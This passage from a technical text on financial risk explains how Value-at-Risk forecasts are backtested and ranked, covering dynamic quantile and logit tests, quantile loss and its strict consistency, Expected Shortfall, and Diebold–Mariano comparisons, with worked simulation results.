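Linear regression is an odd choice for modelling violations, which are zeros and ones, because it can predict negative probabilities. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Pham (2012), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk: From Dynamic Quantile to Dynamic Binary Tests*, argue for models made for binary outcomes, such as logit and probit. In a logit model, the probability of a violation is eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), which always lies between zero and one, where z is a linear combination of the explanatory variables. Like Kupiec's test, their test uses a likelihood ratio, here to compare the fit of this model with that of a constant probability p.

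If the only variable besides the constant is yesterday's violation, the logit model has one violation probability for days after a violation and another for days after a day without one. This makes it the same model as Christoffersen's Markov chain, and it gives the same statistic of 19 for the running example. The linear DQ test with the same two variables gives 125. The difference comes from the seven days that followed a violation. Three of them had violations, while the expected number under the null hypothesis is 0.07. The DQ statistic squares this deviation and divides it by the small variance implied by a correct forecast, while the likelihood ratio grows much more slowly as the deviation increases.

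The statistic of 125 would correspond to a p-value with 27 zeros after the decimal point, which is not credible with only seven violations. The chi-squared distribution approximates the linear test statistic poorly in a sample this small. If the regression includes four lags, almost any two violations within four trading days of each other lead to a rejection at the 5% level. Correct 99% forecasts produce such a pair in about 9% of years, so the test's true size is nearly twice the intended 5%.

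One remedy, used in *Extending the Limits of Backtesting*, is to replace the chi-squared distribution with Poisson-type distributions, which have the same kind of discrete steps as the test statistics. In simulations this brought the size much closer to its nominal level. Another remedy is to simulate the critical values, as for the count test. When VaR is one of the variables, the simulation also has to generate VaR forecasts, which requires some assumption about them.

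### How often the tests detect historical simulation

Christoffersen and colleagues compared the tests on historical simulation, the method that most banks use. They obtained the daily profits and losses of four trading desks at a large international bank and fitted a GARCH model to each, with fat-tailed shocks and volatility that responds differently to gains and losses. They then simulated 10,000 records from each fitted model and forecast VaR by historical simulation with the last 250 days. These forecasts are wrong by construction because they largely ignore changes in volatility. Their DQ test is the logit version, which uses yesterday's violation and the VaR forecast as predictors.

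The table gives their results for 99% VaR, with tests at the 10% level. The left columns show how often each test rejected correct forecasts with chi-squared critical values. The right columns use simulated critical values and show how often each test rejected historical simulation, as a range over the four desks.

| Test | Correct, 250 days | Correct, 500 | Correct, 1,000 | Historical simulation, 250 days | 500 | 1,000 |
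|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec | 12% | 7% | 12% | 7–21% | 2–16% | 1–9% |
| Markov | 5% | 7% | 8% | 7–23% | 6–21% | 4–20% |
| Ljung–Box, five lags | 10% | 13% | 15% | 12–32% | 15–42% | 15–52% |
| Weibull durations | 11% | 18% | 16% | 8–16% | 7–18% | 5–27% |
| Geometric durations | 53% | 23% | 12% | 14–41% | 8–41% | 4–50% |
| DQ, logit | 5% | 7% | 7% | 33–47% | 33–45% | 53–62% |

The discrete duration test with chi-squared critical values rejects more than half of all correct forecasts on one year of data, so it is unusable with those values. The Markov and DQ tests instead reject correct forecasts less often than intended, which also lowers their power unless the tester simulates the critical values.

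Kupiec's test only counts violations, and it gets worse at detecting the flaws in historical simulation as the sample grows. Historical simulation takes its VaR from the largest recent losses, so over several years the violation rate stays close to 1% regardless of volatility. The Markov test does not improve with more data either. Malecka (2021) cites four earlier studies that found the test's power unsatisfactory.

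The DQ test had the highest power for every desk and sample size at the 99% level, and its advantage was largest for the third desk. It rejected 53% of that desk's 1,000-day samples, while the Ljung–Box test rejected 15% and the Markov test 4%. Volatility at this desk varied little, so violations hardly clustered. The DQ test probably did well because its regression includes the VaR forecast. A VaR based on the two or three largest losses of the past year is noisy, and violations become more likely when it happens to be too low, as they do for the bank that tosses a coin.

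Still, with one or two years of data, the best test missed this defective method more than half the time, even at the lenient 10% level. The one-year figures also slightly overstate the tests' power, because Christoffersen and colleagues left out samples in which they could not compute a test, usually for lack of violations. This removed 10% of the first desk's one-year samples. Counting those as failures to reject lowers the DQ test's power from 42% to 38%.

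At the 95% level there are five times as many violations, and duration tests become competitive with the DQ test. For the fourth desk, the DQ test rejected historical simulation in 59% of samples after 250 days, and the geometric duration test rejected it in 45%. After 1,000 days, the duration test rejected it more often, in 84% of samples compared with 73% for the DQ test. The simulations cover only one wrong forecasting method and four similar volatility models, so a different forecasting error could favour a different test.

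When Christoffersen and colleagues applied the tests to the desks' actual forecasts, they concluded that VaR was inaccurate for three of the four desks. The evidence is strongest for the third desk, which had one violation in 623 days, when about six were expected. Six tests rejected its forecasts, mainly because VaR was too high. Only one test rejected the second desk's forecasts, a DQ test that used the VaR forecasts of all four desks. Two of eleven tests rejected the fourth desk's forecasts at the 10% level, and the DQ test was not one of them. With eleven tests, we would expect about one rejection even if the forecasts were correct, so the evidence against the second and fourth desks is weak.

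### The common form of these tests

Nolde and Ziegel show that the count, Markov-type and DQ tests are closely related to a single kind of test. It starts from an identification function, which has an expected value of zero only when the forecast is right. For VaR this is

V(v, L) = 1 − α − 1{L > v}

where 1{L > v} is one if the loss exceeds the forecast and zero otherwise. This is simply −Hit. Nolde and Ziegel call a forecast conditionally calibrated if the expected value of V, given what the forecaster knew the day before, is zero every day. For VaR this is the same as correct conditional coverage.

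To test this, multiply V by something known the day before, called a test function and written hₜ. If the forecast is conditionally calibrated, the product also has an expected value of zero, whatever hₜ is. The reverse is true as well. Suppose violations are too likely on certain days that the forecaster could have identified in advance. Let hₜ be one on those days and zero on all others. The product then has a negative expected value, and the error shows up. The tests differ in their choice of hₜ:

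| Test | Test functions |
|---|---|
| Violation count | A constant |
| Markov | A constant and yesterday's violation |
| Durations | A constant and a function of the days since the last violation |
| Dynamic quantile | A constant, recent violations and the VaR forecast |

For a given set of information, only the true conditional VaR is conditionally calibrated, so we could identify it if we had unlimited data and used every possible test function. In practice we use only a few, and a forecast can fail in ways that none of them detect.

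The common form does not give all these tests the same behaviour in small samples. Nolde and Ziegel average the products hₜVₜ over n days to get a vector m, and use the statistic

T = n m′Ω⁻¹m

where Ω is the average of hₜVₜ(hₜVₜ)′, an estimate of the variance from the data. In large samples it has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per test function. For the running example, with a constant and yesterday's violation, T is 3.6 and the p-value is 0.17. The same two test functions gave 19 with the likelihood ratio and 125 with the DQ statistic, yet this version does not reject at all.

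The seven days after a violation again explain the result. The DQ statistic uses the variance that violations would have under a correct forecast, 0.0099 per day. Nolde and Ziegel's statistic estimates the variance from the record, and three violations in those seven days make that estimate more than forty times as large. Clustering therefore inflates the variance that the statistic uses to judge it. This matters less with thousands of days, but for a single year of 99% forecasts, the likelihood ratio, checked by simulation or by counting arrangements, is a safer choice.

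Nolde and Ziegel's form also allows one-sided tests, for a supervisor who objects only to VaR forecasts that are too low. The test functions must then never be negative, because a negative weight would make an overestimate count as evidence of an underestimate. Yesterday's violation indicator meets this condition, but its demeaned version can be negative. Each test function has its own p-value, and the simplest way to combine them is to compare each one with the significance level divided by the number of test functions. For the bank with seven violations, the constant and yesterday's violation each give a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. At the 5% level, the threshold for two test functions is 0.025, so this test does not reject the bank's forecasts either.

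## Quantile loss and why it is strictly consistent

Ranking VaR forecasts, unlike testing them, requires a strictly consistent score, one whose expected value is lowest only at the true VaR. Squared error and absolute error, the most familiar scores, don't have this property, because expected squared error is lowest at the mean and expected absolute error is lowest at the median. If losses are standard normal, the mean and median are both zero, so a bank would get the best expected score under either by reporting a VaR of zero.

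Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated forecasts evaluated with a score that does not match the quantity being forecast. One forecaster knew how the data were generated and reported the true conditional mean of a volatile asset value every day. Another always reported 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the mean absolute error was 0.97 for the first and 0.96 for the second. The first forecaster had the higher error only because reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median was less than half the mean. Reporting the median would have reduced the error to 0.86.

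### The loss for one day

For VaR, the standard choice is the quantile loss:

S(v, L) = (1 − α)v + (L − v)₊

Here (L − v)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the forecast, or zero if there is no violation. At the 99% level, a forecast of 2.3 scores 0.023 on a day without a violation. A loss of 2.4 raises the score to 0.123, and a loss of 24 raises it to 21.723.

The formula can be read as the cost of holding capital. Suppose a bank sets aside v euros each evening. Every euro set aside costs one cent, and every euro of loss the capital doesn't cover costs one euro. A retailer who orders stock before knowing demand has the same problem, since leftover stock and missed sales both cost money. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and its solution is a quantile of demand.

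Most of the literature writes the score as the pinball loss, also called tick loss:

P(v, L) = (1{L ≤ v} − α)(v − L)

On a day without a violation this is (1 − α)(v − L), which equals (1 − α)v − (1 − α)L. On a day with a violation it is α(L − v), which we can rewrite as (1 − α)v + (L − v) − (1 − α)L. In both cases

P(v, L) = S(v, L) − (1 − α)L

The last term does not contain the forecast, so on any given day the difference in score between two forecasts is the same under both versions. Pinball loss is convenient because it is zero when the forecast equals the loss and positive otherwise. Quantile loss can be negative, but its minimum has a useful interpretation, discussed below with ES.

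### The proof

Let F be the distribution function of the loss, so that F(u) = P(L ≤ u), and let q be the true VaR. The excess over the forecast is an integral:

(L − v)₊ = ∫ 1{L > u} du, with u running from v to infinity

The integrand is one for every u between v and L and zero beyond L, so the integral measures the distance between them. The expected value of 1{L > u} is 1 − F(u), which gives

E[S(v, L)] = (1 − α)v + ∫ (1 − F(u)) du, with u running from v to infinity

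Now raise v slightly. The first term grows at the rate 1 − α, and the integral shrinks at the rate 1 − F(v), because it starts later. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − α) − (1 − F(v)) = F(v) − α

An extra euro of capital costs one cent every day and saves one euro on days when the loss exceeds the existing capital by at least one euro. It is worth holding as long as such days are more than 1% of the total.

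Below the true VaR, F(v) is less than α, so the slope is negative and the expected loss falls as v rises. Above it, F(v) is at least α, so the expected loss cannot fall any further. Adding up the slopes between q and v gives the cost of a wrong forecast:

E[S(v, L)] − E[S(q, L)] = ∫ (F(u) − α) du, with u running from q to v

If v is too low, the integral is positive because it runs backwards over negative values. If v is too high, the integral is also positive, as long as F rises above α immediately after q. Under that condition, any wrong forecast has a higher expected loss than the true VaR, which is what strict consistency means. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) uses the same integral to measure how much a retailer loses by ordering the wrong quantity.

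The proof needs two conditions. The average loss must be finite, which rules out only extremely fat tails, and the α-quantile must be unique.

The argument also holds when the distribution changes from day to day. We can apply it each evening to the conditional distribution of the next day's loss, so the conditional VaR minimises the expected score on every day. The integral also shows that if two forecasts are both too low or both too high, the one closer to the true VaR has the lower expected score. Nolde and Ziegel call this property order sensitivity.

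Except where v = L, the slope of S(v, L) in v is 1 − α − 1{L > v}, which is the identification function used in the coverage and DQ tests. These tests therefore check whether the slope of the quantile loss is zero on average, as it should be at the minimum.

### When the quantile is not unique

Suppose a portfolio loses 100 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. For every u from 0 up to 100, F(u) is exactly 0.99, so the slope of the expected quantile loss is zero. Forecasts of 0 and 99 both have an expected quantile loss of 1, so average quantile loss can't distinguish them, however much data is available. VaR is defined as the smallest quantile, so the correct forecast is 0, but the score can only identify the interval from 0 to 100.

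The true VaR still minimises the expected loss here, but so do other values, so the score is consistent but not strictly consistent for VaR as a single number. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) show in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* that the minimising values always form a closed interval with VaR at its left end. In practice, multiple minimising values arise mainly in small samples. If a bank estimates its 99% VaR from 200 equally weighted days, any number between the third-largest and the second-largest loss minimises the average quantile loss.

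### What wrong forecasts cost

For a standard normal loss we can calculate the expected score exactly. With φ for the normal density,

E[S(v, L)] = (1 − α)v + φ(v) − v(1 − F(v))

At the true 99% VaR of 2.326, 1 − F(v) equals 1 − α, so the first and last terms cancel and the expected loss is φ(2.326), or 0.02665. The table compares this with the expected loss from reporting other quantiles.

| Quantile reported as the 99% VaR | Forecast | Violation rate | Expected loss | Above the minimum |
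|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.645 | 5% | 0.03734 | 40% |
| 97% | 1.881 | 3% | 0.03043 | 14% |
| 98% | 2.054 | 2% | 0.02788 | 4.6% |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1% | 0.02665 | 0% |
| 99.5% | 2.576 | 0.5% | 0.02734 | 2.6% |
| 99.9% | 3.090 | 0.1% | 0.03118 | 17% |

A bank that reports its 98% quantile instead of its 99% quantile has twice the right number of violations, yet its expected quantile loss is only 4.6% above the minimum. The increase is small because the slope of the expected quantile loss, F(v) − α, is never steeper than −0.01 between the two quantiles. The curve is nearly flat around its minimum because few losses fall in that part of the tail.

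Random variation can easily hide such a small difference. The lower forecast scores better by 0.0027 on the 98% of days when the loss stays below both forecasts. On the other 2% of days, it scores worse by up to 0.27. The difference averages 0.0012 a day in favor of the true VaR, but its standard deviation is 0.031, about 25 times as large. In roughly 28% of years, the bank with twice the right violation rate would have a better average score than a bank reporting the true VaR.

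These figures also show why a score that uses the size of losses can still single out a quantile. A loss of 24 adds far more to both banks' scores than a loss of 2.4, but the difference between the scores is 0.27 for any loss above the higher forecast, so the size of such a loss doesn't affect the ranking.

Large errors are easier to see in the average quantile loss. Suppose the random forecaster from the DQ discussion reports 10 on 99% of days and −10 on the rest. The high report has an expected quantile loss of 0.1, since a standard normal portfolio loss practically never reaches 10. The low report has an expected quantile loss of 9.9, which is −0.1 plus 10, the average amount by which the portfolio loss exceeds the report. The overall average is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 9.9 = 0.198, over seven times the minimum.

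Quantile loss also distinguishes the lazy forecaster, who reports 4.11 on both calm and turbulent days, from the careful one. The lazy forecaster's expected loss is 0.0484, which is 21% higher than the careful forecaster's 0.0400. Most of the gap comes from calm days, when a VaR of 4.11 ties up far too much capital. On turbulent days, when the lazy forecast understates the risk, its expected loss is only 4.6% higher than the careful forecast's. A supervisor who worries mainly about understated risk may object that quantile loss puts too much emphasis on the calm-day error.

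### Why not score the violation rate?

The distance between a forecast's violation rate and 1% is not a consistent criterion for ranking forecasts, and a forecaster can score better on it than the true VaR would.

Suppose losses are standard normal and a bank reports a VaR of 10 on 248 days of the year and −10 on two days of its choice. It will have two violations, a rate of 0.8%, which misses the 1% target by 0.2 percentage points. Correct forecasts can never come closer over 250 days, because hitting the target exactly would take 2.5 violations, and in 53% of years they miss by more. By this criterion the bank's useless forecasts beat perfect ones, but the useless forecasts have an average quantile loss of about 0.178, nearly seven times the minimum.

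Turning the criterion into a daily score makes it worse. If the score is the squared difference between the violation indicator and 1%, it equals 0.9801 on a day with a violation and 0.0001 on any other day. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected score by reporting a VaR so large that it is never violated. This gives an expected score of 0.0001, compared with 0.0099 for the true VaR.

Quantile loss can also rank forecasts in the wrong order when forecasters report their true estimates. Nolde and Ziegel simulated a GARCH process with fat-tailed shocks and compared the true conditional 99% VaR with historical simulation over three window lengths.

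| Forecast | Violation rate, 5,000 days | Average quantile loss | Violation rate, 95,000 days | Average quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional VaR | 1.08% | 0.0275 | 1.04% | 0.0309 |
| Historical simulation, 250 days | 1.42% | 0.0303 | 1.57% | 0.0427 |
| Historical simulation, 500 days | 1.20% | 0.0309 | 1.34% | 0.0428 |
| Historical simulation, 1,000 days | 0.96% | 0.0302 | 1.16% | 0.0429 |

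Over 5,000 days, about twenty years, historical simulation with the longest window had a violation rate closer to 1% than the true VaR did, but its average quantile loss was 10% higher. With 95,000 days, the true VaR ranks first on both criteria, but the order of the other three still depends on the criterion. A longer window steadily brings the violation rate closer to 1% but hardly changes the average loss, because the forecasts also respond more slowly to volatility, and in this simulation the two effects roughly cancel.

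### The whole family of scores for VaR

Quantile loss is not the only strictly consistent score for VaR. Take any strictly increasing function G, apply it to both the forecast and the loss, and the result is another one:

S(v, L) = (1 − α − 1{L > v})G(v) + 1{L > v}G(L)

Choosing G(x) = x gives the quantile loss. The other choices of G also give strictly consistent losses because an increasing function preserves order. L exceeds the forecast v exactly when G(L) exceeds G(v), and the α-quantile of G(L) is G(q), so we are scoring a quantile forecast on a different scale. The average of G(L) in the upper tail must be finite, and q must again be unique.

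If G is smooth, the slope of the expected score is G′(v)(F(v) − α). *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) presents this as a case of Osband's principle, by which the slope of a consistent score is an identification function times a weight that depends only on the forecast. The choice of G therefore determines how much errors count at different levels of VaR, but does not change which forecast minimizes the expected score.

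*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that every consistent score for a quantile is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ. The elementary score for θ is the pinball form with G set to a step function that jumps from zero to one at θ. It equals 1 − α if the forecast was above θ and the loss was not, α if the loss was above θ and the forecast was not, and zero otherwise. The pinball loss gives all thresholds equal weight.

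The main practical alternative is G(x) = log x, for forecasts that are always positive. With it, multiplying all forecasts and losses by the same positive number does not change the difference between two forecasts' scores. A 10% error therefore carries the same expected penalty on a calm day as on a turbulent one, provided the loss distributions differ only in scale. Under quantile loss, the expected penalty doubles when the standard deviation doubles.

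The choice of G can change how two imperfect forecasts rank. Suppose one forecaster is right on calm days but reports 4.11 instead of 4.65 on turbulent days, which is 12% too low. Another is right on turbulent days but reports 2.00 instead of 2.33 on calm days, which is 14% too low. Quantile loss ranks the second forecaster higher, because its error raises the expected loss by 0.0018 on the days it occurs, compared with 0.0024 for the first. The logarithmic score ranks the first higher, because its percentage error is smaller. Neither ranking is a mistake, since strict consistency guarantees only that the true VaR comes first in expectation.

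How often this matters in practice is less clear. Nolde and Ziegel used both scores to rank six methods of forecasting VaR for the NASDAQ index over 10,920 days, and the two rankings were the same. They see an advantage in the logarithmic score when losses have very fat tails, because it requires weaker assumptions about those tails.

The family is older than its use in finance. Gneiting finds the basic property of the pinball loss in books by Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Ferguson (1967). Koenker and Bassett built quantile regression on this loss in 1978, and Engle and Manganelli later used quantile regression to estimate CAViaR. Thomson described the general family in 1979, in a paper on getting a well-informed manager to reveal a firm's production possibilities, and Saerens derived it again in 2000 in a journal on neural networks. Gneiting's 2011 paper brings these results together and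 states the converse, that under mild regularity conditions every consistent score for a quantile has this form, up to a term that does not depend on the forecast. In a companion article, *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (2011), he credits Komunjer with a similar characterisation.

### The minimum is the Expected Shortfall

The smallest expected quantile loss for a standard normal loss is 0.02665, and the 99% ES is 2.665. This is not a coincidence. At the true VaR, the expected loss is (1 − α)q + E[(L − q)₊]. For a continuous distribution, violations have probability 1 − α, and on those days the loss exceeds q by ES − q on average. Therefore

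minimum of E[S(v, L)] = (1 − α)q + (1 − α)(ES − q) = (1 − α)ES

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved this in a slightly different form. They divide the quantile loss by 1 − α, so that the minimum of v + E[(L − v)₊]/(1 − α) over all v is ES itself. Their aim was to choose portfolios rather than judge forecasts. With this formula, an investor can find the portfolio with the lowest ES by minimizing over the portfolio and v together, without first calculating VaR for every candidate.

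Their first proof assumes that the distribution function has no jumps. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), removes that restriction. The portfolio that loses 100 with probability 1% provides a simple check of the result. Its minimum expected quantile loss is 1, which is 1% of 100, the average of its VaRs at all levels above 99%.

The identity holds only for the quantile loss. *Sensitivity Measures Based on Scoring Functions* (2022) shows that other members of the family involve the ES of the transformed loss G(L).

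The average quantile loss therefore depends on how risky the portfolio was as well as how good the forecasts were. In the example of calm and turbulent days, a perfect forecast has an expected loss of 0.027 on calm days and 0.053 on turbulent ones. A bank with a lower average loss than another bank may hold safer positions rather than have better forecasts. Comparisons make sense only between forecasts for the same portfolio on the same days.

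### Why this does not give a score for ES forecasts

Quantile loss does not evaluate ES forecasts, even though its minimum expected value equals (1 − α) times the true ES, because the formula does not include the ES forecast. If two banks forecast the same losses and both report a VaR of 2.33, their quantile losses are identical every day, even if one reports an ES of 2.67 and the other an ES of 5.

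Quantile loss cannot properly evaluate an ES forecast entered in place of v, because it still scores the forecast as a quantile. For standard normal losses, the true ES of 2.665 has an expected quantile loss of 0.0278. A bank that wrongly reported the VaR of 2.326 as its ES would get a better score, the minimum of 0.0267.

One could also divide the average quantile loss by 1 − α and compare the result with the reported ES. This works only if the VaR forecasts are right, because errors in them make the result overstate ES. A bank that reports a VaR of 2.054 would get 2.79 on average instead of 2.67, so an accurate ES forecast would appear too low. With the random forecaster's reports, the figure would be 19.8.

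One could still try to build a daily score from this comparison, by squaring the distance between the ES forecast e and that day's value:

(e − v − (L − v)₊/(1 − α))²

If v is fixed at the true VaR, the expected value of this expression is lowest when e is the true ES. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, call ES conditionally elicitable because one can forecast VaR first and then treat it as known when forecasting ES.

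The score fails when the forecaster chooses both VaR and ES. With standard normal losses, the true VaR and ES have an expected score of about 21, because the term (L − v)₊/(1 − α) is zero on most days and very large on a few. A forecaster who reports 10 for both almost never has a violation, so that term is practically always zero and the absurd forecasts get a nearly perfect score. Gneiting proved that no score for the ES forecast alone can be strictly consistent over a reasonably broad class of distributions, but *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) gives scores that are strictly consistent for the two forecasts together.

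## Comparing two forecasters by their average loss

Average quantile loss ranks two VaR forecasts, but over a year or two the ranking is partly luck. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the test that is usually used to judge whether a difference in average loss is more than luck.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test needs two sets of forecasts for the same portfolio on the same days. Let vₜ be the bank's VaR forecast for day t and bₜ the forecast of a benchmark model. The difference in their quantile losses is

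dₜ = S(vₜ, Lₜ) − S(bₜ, Lₜ)

It is positive on days when the bank did worse. The test statistic divides the average difference over n days by its standard error:

T = d̄ / (σ̂/√n)

If the two forecasters have the same expected loss, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) develops a version of the theory for models that may be wrong and have estimated parameters. The test then compares whole forecasting methods, including their estimation error.

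If the daily differences are uncorrelated, σ̂² is simply their variance. Large differences tend to come in bunches when markets are volatile, so Nolde and Ziegel use an estimate that allows for autocorrelation. A common version is

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2 × Σ (1 − k/(K + 1)) γₖ, with k running from 1 to K

where γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart.

Suppose the supervisor of the bank with seven violations in 250 days runs a second model on the same portfolio as a benchmark. Its VaR is €0.3 million higher every day, but all seven of the bank's violations were large enough to exceed it too, so counting violations cannot distinguish the two models. The bank's forecast loss (in millions) is 0.003 lower than the benchmark's on each of the 243 days without a violation, because the bank set aside less capital, and 0.297 higher on each of the seven violation days. Over all 250 days, the bank's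 average loss is 0.0054 higher. With the ordinary variance, T is 1.73, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.042.

But three of the violations came the day after another one. Allowing for correlation between neighbouring days (K = 1) lowers T to 1.45 and raises the p-value to 0.073, so the evidence against the bank is no longer significant at the 5% level.

### A few tail days decide the result

In this example, violations on seven days add 2.08 to the bank's total disadvantage, and the other 243 days subtract 0.73. With two such violations instead of seven, the bank would have had the lower average loss.

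Tail days also determine σ̂, which makes the normal approximation unreliable in short samples. Suppose losses are standard normal and one forecaster reports the true 99% VaR, 2.33, while another reports the 98% quantile, 2.05. In one year out of 26, at most one loss exceeds 2.05. If the only such loss is 2.20, the lower forecast scores better by the same small amount on 249 days and worse on one. Because the year contains almost no information about the tail, the differences hardly vary, so the standard error is tiny and T is 3.7 in favour of the wrong forecaster.

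The amount of data the test needs depends on the kind of error. The next table compares each wrong forecast with the true VaR, using the large-sample approximation and a one-sided test at the 5% level. For the lazy forecaster, who always reports 4.11, we assume that calm and turbulent days arrive in random order.

| Wrong forecast | Violation rate | Days for 80% power, Diebold–Mariano | What a violation count detects |
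|---|---|---|---|
| 98% quantile reported as 99% VaR | 2% | about 3,800 | 78% of cases after 1,000 days |
| Lazy forecaster | 1% | about 250 | nothing |

Quantile loss changes little near its minimum, so a loss comparison is a poor substitute for a coverage test when VaR is slightly too low every day. It is much better at detecting a forecast that ignores changes in risk.

### A burden of proof for the bank

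Fissler and colleagues proposed that supervisors use the Diebold–Mariano test to compare a bank's internal model with a standard model. The test can start from either of two null hypotheses:

- The internal model predicts at least as well as the standard model. The bank passes unless the data contradict this.
- The internal model predicts at most as well as the standard model. The bank passes only if the data contradict this.

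The first version resembles an ordinary backtest, in which the supervisor has to show that something is wrong, while the second requires the bank to show that its model is better. Fissler and colleagues compare the second version to drug approval, where the most convincing way for a company to show that its drug works is to beat the alternative in a trial.

Running both tests at the 5% level gives three zones. If T is above 1.645, the internal model is significantly worse and falls in the red zone. If T is below −1.645, it is significantly better and falls in the green zone. Values in between fall in the yellow zone, where whether the bank passes depends on the choice of null hypothesis. The bank in the example has a T of 1.45, which puts it in the yellow zone. It would pass if the supervisor had to show that the model is worse, and fail if the bank had to show that it is better.

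These colours differ in meaning from the Basel Committee's. The Committee sets its zones by applying stricter and looser cut-offs to one violation count, while the comparative zones use a single significance level and separate clear decisions from unclear ones.

The comparison needs a benchmark that produces daily VaR forecasts. Nolde and Ziegel point out that the regulators' existing standardised approaches do not, and suggest filtered historical simulation with a flexible GARCH model instead. They would run the comparison only after the bank has passed a calibration test, which makes sense because a green result against a bad benchmark shows very little.

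### What information is worth

Fissler and colleagues tested this on simulated returns with a mean that changes every day and a variance of 1 around that mean. One forecaster knows each day's mean. The other knows only the overall distribution, which has a variance of 2, so it reports the same VaR every day. For both forecasters, violations are independent and have a probability of exactly 1% each day, and over 250 days the Basel count puts each in the green zone about 89% of the time. The comparative VaR test put the informed forecaster in the green zone in 88% of 10,000 simulated years and never in the red zone. Swapping the two forecasters only reverses the sign of T, so a bank that used the constant forecast against an informed benchmark would land in the red zone 88% of the time.

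The two-volatility example has the same structure, with the lazy forecaster's expected quantile loss 21% higher than the careful one's (0.0484 against 0.0400). Dividing these losses by 1 − α gives the Expected Shortfall, which is 4.84 for someone who doesn't know what kind of day is coming and averages 4.00 for someone who does.

Suppose two forecasters each report the true VaR given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that the better-informed forecaster has a lower average loss under every strictly consistent score, unless the extra information never changes the forecast. The better-informed forecaster could always copy the other's number, and reports a different one only when it has a lower expected loss given the extra information.

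Holzmann and Eulert simulated GARCH returns and compared the true conditional VaR, which uses the day's volatility, with the best constant VaR. The conditional VaR's expected quantile loss was 31% lower at the 99% level, 15% lower at 95% and only 4% lower at 80%.

They then made the comparison realistic by estimating everything from the previous 500 days. They compared a GARCH forecast with a normal VaR based on the 500-day mean and standard deviation. At the 5% level, the Diebold–Mariano test favored GARCH in 46% to 57% of samples with 250 days, depending on the GARCH parameters, and in 86% to 95% with 1,000 days. On more than 3,200 days of returns for the German DAX index and four large German companies, the average loss was 19% to 29% lower for GARCH than for the normal VaR, and all five differences were significant.

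More information did not always lower the average loss when the model's parameters had to be estimated. Holzmann and Eulert also forecast the VaR of two-stock portfolios, first from the portfolio's own past returns and then from the separate histories of both stocks. The separate histories contain more information but require a model with more parameters. In simulations with the true parameters, using the separate histories lowered the expected loss by at most 6%. With real stocks and estimated parameters, the larger model had the higher average loss in 5 of 12 cases, and none of the differences was significant.

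### Ten forecasting methods in a simulation

Nolde and Ziegel tested the approach on a wider range of methods. They simulated returns with GARCH volatility and skewed, fat-tailed shocks, re-estimated each model on a moving window of 500 days, and evaluated 5,000 one-day forecasts. The models assumed normal, Student's t or skewed t shocks, and only the skewed t was correct. For each assumption, they estimated the tail quantile in three ways: from the assumed distribution (parametric), from past standardised residuals (filtered historical simulation), and from a curve fitted to the 60 largest residuals (extreme value theory).

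The table shows their results for 99% VaR, with average scores converted to the quantile loss used here. The calibration test is their two-sided test, which uses a constant and the VaR forecast as test functions.

| Assumed shocks | Tail quantile | Violation rate | Calibration p-value | Average quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | Known | 0.9% | 0.576 | 0.01661 |
| Skewed t | Extreme value | 0.9% | 0.270 | 0.01693 |
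| Skewed t | Parametric | 0.9% | 0.221 | 0.01699 |
| Student's t | Extreme value | 1.0% | 0.140 | 0.01706 |
| Normal | Extreme value | 1.0% | 0.186 | 0.01712 |
| Skewed t | Historical | 1.1% | 0.018 | 0.01734 |
| Student's t | Historical | 1.1% | 0.029 | 0.01739 |
| Normal | Historical | 1.1% | 0.007 | 0.01740 |
| Student's t | Parametric | 1.8% | 0.000 | 0.01761 |
| Normal | Parametric | 2.5% | 0.000 | 0.01865 |

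Loss and calibration agree well here. At the 5% level, the calibration test rejects the five methods with the highest losses and none of the others. A test based only on the violation rate rejects only the two ranked last.

Most of the average losses are close together. The best estimated method has an average loss 2% higher than the true model's, and the worst has one 12% higher. In pairwise Diebold–Mariano tests using quantile loss, the true model was significantly better than every other method, and the normal parametric model was significantly worse than all the others.

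Nolde and Ziegel found that rankings needed at least 1,000 days to become reasonably stable. They also compared the methods on 1,000 samples of 250 days. The true model had a lower quantile loss than a given competitor in only 70% to 83% of these samples, depending on the competitor. In one sample, a volatile estimation period preceded a calm year. The true model had no violations and came last of the ten methods, while the normal parametric model, the worst over 5,000 days (about twenty years), came first.

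Nolde and Ziegel's NASDAQ comparison covered 10,920 days ending in May 2016 and left out the Student's t models, since the skewed t includes them. The two extreme value methods again had the lowest losses (0.03565 with skewed t shocks and 0.03568 with normal ones), and they were the only methods that a test of the violation rate did not reject. The normal parametric model had violations on 2.3% of days and a loss 8% above the best, and it was in the red zone against all five others. The skewed t parametric model had a loss less than 1% above the best, but it was still in the red zone against both extreme value methods. A difference that small would not be detectable with 250 days of data.

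### Ranking by a backtest statistic

Choosing between methods by their backtest statistics alone, without comparing their losses, can mislead, even though loss and calibration often agree. In the earlier comparison with historical simulation, for example, a 1,000-day window came closer to a 1% violation rate than the true VaR did.

Nolde and Ziegel found the same problem with a statistic for 97.5% ES. It is calculated by subtracting the ES forecast from the loss on each violation day, dividing by that day's volatility, and averaging the results. Correct forecasts give a value near zero. Over 5,000 days, the value was 0.144 for the true ES and 0.059 for historical simulation with a 250-day window, so historical simulation looked better. Over 95,000 days, the value for the true ES was −0.010, but historical simulation with a 500-day window was still marginally closer to zero, at 0.008. A strictly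 consistent score for VaR and ES together ranked the true forecasts first in both samples.

More data does not solve this problem, because the errors of forecasts that are too high on some days and too low on others can also average to zero. A bank that chooses its model by such a statistic has an incentive to balance its errors rather than reduce them.

### When the choice of score decides the winner

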